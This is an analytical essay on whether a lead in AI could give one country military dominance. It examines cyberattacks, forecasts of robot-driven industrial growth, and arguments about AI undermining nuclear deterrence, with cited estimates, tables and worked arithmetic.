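Defenders also remove vulnerabilities while the attacker prepares. If they remove 10% each month, about half will remain after six months. If defenders with better AI remove 30% a month, only about 12% will remain. The attacker can look for replacements, but it has to test each one and change the plan. The attacker has more time when the target is old industrial equipment, because the owners rarely patch it.

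Disabling the rival's ability to retaliate is harder still because the rival may already have access to networks inside the attacker's own country. China could use its existing access to American power and water networks from almost any working computer. The United States would have to find and remove that access before striking China, which is slow defensive work across thousands of organisations.

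Even a successful cyberstrike might disrupt a country only temporarily. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting. A state that loses its banks and telephones for a week still has its soldiers, ships and missiles, and possibly nuclear weapons.

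Disruption is far more useful when other forces are ready to exploit it. Sutton said the Pentagon wants to deny data to its enemies as it goes into a physical fight. Trump said a cyberattack had caused the power cuts during the capture of Maduro in January, although experts told CyberScoop that the visible physical attacks could explain them. Either way, soldiers still had to capture him. A country that wanted to exploit a six-month cyber lead against China would need enough ships, aircraft and missiles when the lead began.

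A million AI programmers might prolong the disruption from a cyberattack by attacking again each time the victim restored its systems. Months without reliable electricity, payments or fuel deliveries could do far more damage than a single blackout, and perhaps force a government to negotiate. But a rival six months behind would also have very capable AI to help it repair and isolate its networks, and it could retaliate with missiles long before its economy collapsed.

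Mitre warned that what governments believe about a rival's AI could matter as much as what the AI can do. Such beliefs are especially hard to check for cyber weapons, because an attaché can't count the exploits stored on another country's computers the way Britain could count German battleships in 1909.

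## Robots and automated factories

Producing more missiles requires factories and workers, which better targeting and successful cyberattacks don't provide. If AI could control robots well enough to do all factory work, a country could build new factories without finding people to staff them, and some of those factories could make more robots. An *industrial explosion* is the very fast growth of physical production that might follow. Researchers describe its speed by a *doubling time*, the time it takes output or a stock of weapons to double.

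The researcher Carl Shulman made the case for such growth in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He thought a machine economy might copy all its parts every few months. A country that stayed out of this growth could then face rivals with economies ten, a hundred and eventually a thousand times as large as its own. Three more detailed analyses have since estimated doubling times for production, ranging from weeks to years.

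### What robots could do in November 2026

On 10 November Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The company had tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was running, according to *DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng.

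A 96% success rate may be good enough when a person nearby can correct the mistakes, but a factory without people needs a much higher one. Suppose a product takes 50 steps and nobody fixes errors. If robots do each step correctly 96% of the time, only about 13% of the products will come out right. If they do each step correctly 99.9% of the time, about 95% will.

Robots still had trouble with tasks that require dexterous fingers. In July, Google's previous model could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it could screw in a bulb in only 36% and tie a rubbish bag in 44%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google says the new model raised success rates by 30–100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Even if the new model doubled the 36% rate, it would fail to screw in the bulb in more than a quarter of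 attempts.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the field for Epoch AI in February. Robots were already picking varied items in warehouses with more than 99% reliability, because companies could arrange the building around them. Most robotic assembly was still confined to laboratories. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and few developers had shown that theirs could handle unfamiliar objects or places. One exception in assembly was the Chinese battery maker CATL, which said its humanoids plugged connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability.

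General-purpose language models can now also control robots, to a limited extent. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Anthropic found that such models mostly fail when they have to control each joint directly, but do much better when they supervise a separate program that can already move the robot.

Robots could therefore do some factory jobs in November 2026, but they were far from able to run a whole factory. All three analyses assume much better robots from the start.

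### How fast people could build robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume almost unlimited demand and ample funding, with human engineers, managers and workers still running the factories. Their estimates mostly leave out robots building other robots.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output by the end of 2030 |
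|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No separate estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

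The 2030 figures assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière put little weight on the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Manufacturers would first have to build factories. In China this can take six to nine months if money is no constraint, but it usually takes 10 to 12. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. In Western countries it usually takes two years or more, but an American company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and only 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

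The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades some of the speed for the force to lift a limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about three million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six of that type, so current production would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoid makers bought them all. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière still think strong demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, because making reducers requires much less precision than making chips.

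### Wartime production surges

Denain and Rivière also looked at how sudden demand affected production in the past. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means output doubled every year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
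| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a similar shock might multiply a robot industry's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots, which already grows about 2.3-fold a year, would then grow roughly three- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to eight months. Output of drones, robotic arms and other established types would double every 10 to 16 months.

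The drone row's growth rate of 1.32 times a year looks too low for military drones. Ukraine alone made about 300,000 FPV drones in 2023. At that rate it would have made about 520,000 in 2025, but it made at least four million. The rate is close to the 1.29 implied by the 33-month doubling time for drones of every kind, so the row almost certainly includes civilian drones and badly understates the growth in military production. Correcting it would not lower the range of 1.4 to 2.2, which matches the figures for aircraft, tanks and shells. It would add another example, besides synthetic rubber, of a new industry growing much faster than that range.

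### Binder's automated economy

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the more radical assumption that AI, using robots for physical tasks, can do all the work that people do, at a competitive cost (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). At present, a country gains little by building more factories than it can staff. People consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the robots that staff them, owners could put far more of their output into expansion.

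Binder estimates the speed from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

An economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how the calculation works. Robots do all the work and count as machines. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory makes two new machines a year and uses 5 tonnes of steel for each. With 100 machines in each industry, the steelworks produce 1,000 tonnes, exactly enough for the 200 new machines the factories can make. The economy grows from 200 machines to 400 in a year, and it will double again the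 next year if its owners divide the new machines equally between the two industries. Any other division would slow growth, because either steel or machine-making capacity would sit unused.

Suppose the economy starts with 180 machines in the steelworks and only 20 in the machine factory, and that nobody can move them. The owners send every new machine to the machine factory until the two industries are equal.

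| Year | Machines in steelworks | Machines in machine factory | New machines made | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 240 |
| 2 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 360 |
| 3 | 180 | 180 | 360 | 720 |

The first doubling, from 200 machines to 400, takes more than two years, even though the same economy can double every year once it has the right mix of industries.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does this for about 400 industries, using American tables from 2017 and adding the cost of robots, computers and replacing worn-out equipment. With factories working their present hours, a fully automated economy with the ideal mix would double in 1.2 years. Running the factories round the clock would cut this to about ten and a half months, but construction delays and costlier mining and energy would bring it back to 1.2 years. Even if robots and computing cost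 ten times as much as Binder expects, the economy would double in about two years at present working hours.

Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today, but would make up 17% in the mix of industries that grows fastest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to that mix while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly, because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy. Under the assumptions he finds most plausible, their output takes four to five years to double, and about half as long to double again.

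These estimates keep production methods as they were in 2017. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets companies choose methods better suited to cheap robot labour, such as doing without offices or using older methods that need more workers and fewer expensive machines. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months. This is less certain than the one-year figure because the data come from industries where nobody has tried to combine these methods.

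### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, follows the process further. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, people still do the physical work and AI directs them, perhaps through phones that monitor their work and give advice. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would be twice as productive, firms would be run three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI would have taken the office jobs. The threefold gain for firms is probably too high. It assumes AI could bring an average firm up to the level of the best, but Binder, citing research on management and productivity, attributes only about a third of the gap between factories to things AI could fix.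 The rest comes from location, pricing and errors in the data.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment it used, so it could in principle reproduce them in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. As a check, they consider a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but making more robots would also require building factories, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

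After that, growth accelerates as robots become cheaper to make. Based on evidence from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things on an atomic scale. Small objects are quicker to build, so the number of robots might eventually double in weeks or even days. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. Unlike these animals, however, robots need industrial plants such as steelworks to be built first.

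It would take years to reach such speeds even on these assumptions. Suppose robots start by doubling once a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 36 months, the next three 18 and the next three 9. The doubling time therefore reaches six weeks after 63 months, when there are 512 times as many robots as at the start. This would take 21 months if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and almost nine years if it halved after every five.

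### Why the estimates differ

| | Denain and Rivière | Binder | Davidson and Hadshar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the factories | People | AI and robots | People directed by AI, then robots |
| What grows | Yearly output of robots | Output of the whole economy | Number of robots and similar machines |
| Production technology | Much as today | Much as today | Keeps improving |
| Doubling time | 5–16 months after a demand shock, depending on the type | 4–5 years at first, then about 1 year | About 1 year at first, eventually weeks or days |

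Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different periods and different things. Denain and Rivière describe roughly the first three years. Binder adds the effect of robots making more robots, and Davidson and Hadshar look ahead to machines that nobody has designed. Binder roughly agrees with Denain and Rivière where their forecasts overlap. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years, and Denain and Rivière think the world might be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

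A small industry can also double much faster than the whole economy. Drone output could grow tenfold in a few years while electricity output hardly changed, because making drones uses so little of a country's output. Binder's slower figures matter more for a war that also needs ships, steel and fuel.

### What could slow it down

The most immediate worry is a shortage of parts. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips would be the bottleneck because the chip industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so producers could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once. This is not entirely reassuring, because a shortage of motors and other small parts delayed American drones in 2026, much as a shortage of armour plate had delayed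 German battleships before 1914. Binder acknowledged that his tables would not show such a shortage within a larger industry.

Energy would slow growth but probably not stop it. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar. Binder also expects prices to rise at first, but mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would do little harm. The exception is oil, whose cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder expects an economy that runs on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead to double in closer to two years than one. He agrees with a critic that one of his calculations included too little battery storage, at four hours, so solar power could cost more than he assumed.

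Some tasks may be hard to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over the making of both goods and ideas, and the tasks left to people slow growth. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works if the remaining task is driving a lorry, but most people could not quickly learn to repair the machines that make chips.

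The slow spread of new technology is a more serious problem for military forecasts. A delay of a few years could last several times as long as a six-month AI lead. Binder calls such a delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is fair for someone predicting the economy of 2070.

Regulation could also slow construction. Binder thinks a ban would eventually fail, because investors could become very rich by building their factories in a neighbouring state or another country, but his fastest estimates assume that permits and other rules cause no delay. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian government able to clear land and direct investment might take the lead in industry even if a rival develops AGI first.

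Another objection is that nobody would want so many goods. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. This may be good reason to doubt that a peaceful economy would grow at the maximum rate, but governments in an arms race can always order more weapons.

Vasco Grilo, reposting an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables show what existing industries could do if robots replaced every worker and owners reinvested nearly everything. They contain no evidence about when robots will be good enough to replace every worker, or whether owners and governments would behave that way. Binder writes that economists who expect slow growth may be correct if full automation never happens.

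Other forecasters expect much slower growth, even with very capable AI. A RAND analysis finds that the economy would be three times larger by 2045 if AI could fully replace human workers than if it only assisted them. At Binder's yearly doubling, an economy would triple in 19 months.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries begin with equal industries, and both double their output every D months once they have automated. One starts H months before the other. The leader is always H/D doublings ahead, so the ratio between their outputs is:

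**Leader's output ÷ rival's output = 2^(H/D)**

| Head start (H) | Doubling time (D) | Ratio with equal industries | Ratio if the rival began with twice the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 2 | 1 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 | 2 |

At Binder's yearly doubling, a six-month head start gives the leader 40% more output than its rival. That would help in a long war but hardly guarantee victory. For six months to give a fourfold advantage, output would have to double every three months. On the path worked out above from Davidson and Hadshar's figures, growth takes four and a half years to reach that rate. A rival that began with twice the industry would cancel a lead of one doubling time. This matters because China already manufactures much more than the United States.

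The head start H depends on both the AI lead L and how long each country takes to get its first automated factories running. It equals L + C2 − C1, as in the window formula, with those times as the conversion lags C1 and C2. If America had a six-month AI lead but needed 24 months to build the factories, and China needed nine, China would start growing nine months earlier and have about 1.7 times America's output. If America instead converted old car plants in eight months, it could start seven months ahead and have 1.5 times China's output.

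Producing weapons faster than a rival takes time to yield a much larger arsenal, because both sides already have stockpiles. Suppose each side has 10,000 missiles and makes 2,000 a year, and the leader's output starts doubling every year six months before the rival's does. After a year, the leader is making missiles 41% faster but has only about 6% more of them, roughly 12,900 against 12,200. After five years, it has 35% more missiles.

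The leader also has to choose between making weapons and making more factories. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output doubles every 20 months. If a leader with a one-year head start spends the other half on weapons, while its rival reinvests everything and doubles yearly, the rival's total output will catch up 30 months after the leader began. The leader would have more weapons by then, but it would need to use them, or threaten to, before the rival began making weapons with its larger industry.

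Ordinary mobilisation might matter more than robots in the first few years. In the Second World War, American fighter production almost tripled each year and tank production more than quadrupled, which is faster than Binder's automated economy would grow. Weapons were a small part of the economy, so the government could move workers and car factories into making them. Such growth stops when there is nothing left to convert, whereas an automated economy could go on doubling. But a country that fell six months behind in robotics could still convert its civilian factories while it caught up.

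Growth on this scale could also bring better weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP might be worth 30 years of technological progress, which could be enough for military dominance. But a larger economy doesn't guarantee such a lead. The American economy was several times the size of the Soviet one in 1949, and the Soviet Union still built an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. Even a fourfold lead in drones and missiles might not be enough to make a nuclear-armed rival give in.

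## Disarming a nuclear rival

Better drones and more factories could let one country defeat another's army, but they would not stop the losing government from firing nuclear missiles at the winner's cities. A country with a *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate, can lose on the battlefield and still be too dangerous to invade. An AI lead could therefore give one state power over all others only if it removed its rivals' ability to retaliate.

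North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the outcome, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger one.

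Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops AGI first. If deterrence survives, they expect the winner of the AI race to win proxy wars and get its way in places such as the South China Sea, where the loser could not credibly threaten nuclear war. The loser could still protect its own territory. If deterrence fails, one country might be able to dictate terms to all others.

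### Aschenbrenner's claim

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead would probably be decisive even against a nuclear-armed state. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

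Aschenbrenner assumes that billions of AI scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is at least ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the advantage he thinks the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Today's AI lead of three to six months would equal only two and a half to five years. For six months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly, partly because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking.

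Neither of his main examples involves a nuclear-armed opponent. The first is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had spent about two decades turning its inventions into the forces that won. In the second, Iran fired 300 missiles at Israel, and Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of them. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions.

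### Pimpale's six requirements

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion from more modest assumptions in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). His argument requires only AI that can do most of the design and office work involved in making military hardware, not superintelligence or better robots.

Pimpale considers a *counterforce strike*, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The attacker would have to do six things at once:

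- prevent the rival from launching its missiles on warning, before the attack arrives
- find and destroy its nuclear submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy the missiles in its underground silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear rival is physically possible and that the main obstacle has been cost. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and producing military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford large numbers of surveillance satellites and interceptors, as well as missiles accurate enough to carry much smaller warheads. He thinks smaller warheads might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*,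 he estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into this capability. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt it.

His case for the tenfold saving rests partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28–48% of their spending, sales and administration another 21–22%, and production the remaining 31–51%. Even if AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70–80%.

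Pimpale expects large savings in production too, because the companies that make parts also spend heavily on engineering and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite where it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Much of that price is development cost spread over a small number of units, so a government buying tens of thousands of satellites would get cheaper star trackers even without AI. A tenfold saving is possible, but the accounts alone do not justify it. Pimpale also expects AI-assisted projects to be limited by how fast people can carry out physical experiments.

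### Interceptors against missiles

Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio to explain why cheaper hardware would matter so much. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If a country spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, its rival has to spend $1 billion to stop them. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the rival could stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million, and building more missiles would become a losing strategy.

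However, a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold saving, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one. The example also assumes that the country building missiles gets no benefit from AI.

| | Cost of an interceptor | Cost of a missile | Spending on interceptors per dollar of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Hundredfold saving for the leader only | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
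| Tenfold saving for the leader only | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Tenfold saving for both | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |

With a tenfold saving, the two sides would spend equal amounts. Once the lagging side had AI good enough to make the same saving, the spending ratio would return to its original level. China might need only months to catch up. Pimpale expects Russia, which has no strong AI industry, to rely on open models several years behind the best. But the leading open-weight model is currently only about three months behind, and Russia could stay fairly close as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their weights.

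The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. Interceptors in orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment most are too far away to help. The Congressional Budget Office examined a system with 7,800 interceptors in space. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, they could engage only ten targets at once, or one for every 780 interceptors. Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Responsible Statecraft that the ratio could be as high as 1,000 to one.

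The CBO's interceptors would cost a little over $700 billion to deploy and maintain for 20 years, or about $70 billion for each missile they could engage at once. Cutting costs by a factor of 10 would reduce that to $7 billion. Cutting them by a factor of 100 would reduce it to $700 million, which is still much more than an intercontinental missile costs.

These figures are a little unfair to Pimpale, because an attacker would use its interceptors only against the missiles that survived its strike. His longer essay proposes about 100,000 space-based interceptors, which could engage about 130 missiles at once at the CBO's ratio. At a tenth of the CBO's unit cost, they would cost about $46 billion a year, or 4% of the nearly $1.1 trillion in *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of next year's defence bill. So Pimpale is right that a superpower could afford such a system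 if costs fell tenfold. But if 130 more of the rival's missiles survived than the attacker expected, they could use up the system's entire capacity.

### The real programmes

Pimpale notes that the United States has started work on several of the systems an attacker would need. Radar works at night and through cloud, so radar satellites could help find mobile launchers and perhaps, in some conditions, submarines. He writes that the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Watching all the oceans continuously would take a very large number of these satellites.

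Even then, satellites would see a submarine only some of the time, and Pimpale thinks that only underwater drones could follow it continuously. He cites American research funding for such drones but does not say when a fleet might be ready. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told 80,000 Hours that current drones have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances.

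More is public about Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump orders plans for a defence against all missile attacks, including those from major powers |
| May 2025 | Trump says it will cost $175 billion and be complete in three years |
| July 2025 | Congress provides nearly $25 billion |
| August 2026 | The programme's director says 12 companies have passed the first of four tests for space-based interceptors |
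| 2027 | Flight tests of the interceptors due to begin |
| Summer 2028 | Planned date for the first working version |
| 2035 | Planned completion |

The 2028 version will be much less ambitious than Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that it will mostly connect existing systems. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that its priorities were defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" and a surprise strike on US leaders. The 2035 version is supposed to add new sensors, communications and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. The government plans to pay companies $3.2 billion in prizes for developing space-based interceptors, and will order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judges it feasible.

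Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimates that a system carrying out Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein complains that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". Outsiders cannot easily check whether he is right, because the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design. If the real system is cheaper because it has far fewer interceptors in space, it will also be less useful against Russia or China.

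Golden Dome already has a funding problem. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for the 2027 financial year, with all but $398 million to come from a separate budget bill that may never pass. In November a Senate committee proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funding to replace part of that money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute put the whole programme at risk. His deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that she was not worried for now because the programme was still using money from 2026.

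The planned completion date is more than ten years after Trump's order, at least twice as long as the two to five years Pimpale estimates. For his estimate to hold, AI would have to speed up testing, production and satellite launches as well as design, and Congress would have to agree on the money much faster.

### The need for near-certainty

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, make the fullest case for doubting that a first strike could succeed. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in November 2025, they describe three ways to stop a rival from retaliating: destroying its weapons, disabling the networks that carry its launch orders, and intercepting its missiles. They think AI could help with all three. But one submarine can carry up to 200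 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine could lose many of its cities.

Suppose a country has 400 missiles and a first strike destroys 95% of them, leaving twenty. If the attacker's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, two will get through on average, and the chance that none will is only about 12%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all twenty, the defences would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each one. America's 44 long-range interceptors each have about a 55% chance of hitting their target, according to Pimpale.

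The attacker also could not rehearse the destruction of a whole arsenal or a disabling cyber strike, though it could test a satellite or an interceptor. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To attack, the president would have to risk the country on that report. Fearon adds that even a superintelligent system would struggle to estimate the attack's chance of success, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody would have data from a real one.

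Defenders could also make the attacker less certain, even without equally good AI. They could put netting over roads, build dummy launchers or move the real ones more often. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system that could order retaliation if its leaders were dead.

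Winter-Levy acknowledges that some strategists don't think an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI made a 95% successful strike possible, American threats in a crisis might become more credible, so even an imperfect capability would probably affect bargaining. But it would not give one country control over the others, because few governments would sacrifice two of their own cities for anything short of survival.

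The Cold War provides some evidence about how governments behave when a first strike looks more feasible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale also describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack, just as it had not during its early atomic monopoly. Temporary openings have occurred, but American leaders have never been confident or desperate enough to use one.

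### Weisiger on moving first

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more generally that the first country with AGI would gain less than people expect. He points out that armed forces deliberately act unpredictably, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose to them. He gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The plan worked, but it was a gamble, because the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

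Weisiger does not think speed would be decisive either. In Ukraine, each new weapon has quickly led to countermeasures. Against a strong opponent, a force using AGI would also keep losing equipment, and could fight only as fast as factories replaced its losses. Even a complete victory might not achieve its political purpose, just as military superiority did not let America establish the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan. Weisiger concludes that countries have little reason to race for AGI in secret, or to attack a rival that is close to building it, unless their leaders believe exaggerated claims about AGI.

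Most of Weisiger's argument is about conventional war, where it is convincing. On nuclear weapons, he relies on the view that they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Pimpale agrees that this has been true so far but claims that AI could reverse it, and Weisiger doesn't really answer that claim. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's points about testing and cheap decoys are better replies, because they would hold even if satellites and interceptors became very cheap.

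### What a rival can do in the meantime

Pimpale thinks the lagging country has three options: build more nuclear weapons, interfere with the leader's AI projects, or negotiate a treaty. He doubts building more weapons would work for long, because the leader could counter each new weapon at lower cost and would develop its next improvement faster. He also sees little reason for the leader to sign a treaty that mainly helps its rival.

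But some precautions are quick and cheap. A country can send more submarines to sea and move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons in days or weeks, and Pimpale accepts that this would make a first strike much harder. Larger projects can be fairly quick too. China built more than 300 new missile silos in about three years from 2020. A country can also develop weapons that missile defences cannot stop. Russia is working on Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

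How much time a rival has depends on what it can see. Winter-Levy distinguishes between visible construction, such as filling the ocean with sensors, and better software for analysing information that the leader already collects. A rival can observe the first for years, but it might not learn about the second until much later. Here are three illustrative cases, in months:

| What the leader develops | Leader is ready in month | Rival notices in month | Rival's response takes | Rival is exposed for |
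|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and interceptors, at about today's pace | 108 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| The same systems, with AI speeding up construction | 24 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| Better software for existing sensors | 1 | 12 | 3 | 14 |

In the first case, the rival finishes its response five years before the leader is ready. The second case is close to what Pimpale has in mind, although the rival could shorten the 18 months by putting its forces on alert while it built more silos. The third case is more worrying because the rival does nothing for a year. But software can't locate a submarine that no sensor has detected, and the rival's everyday precautions would protect it even if it never learned of the breakthrough.

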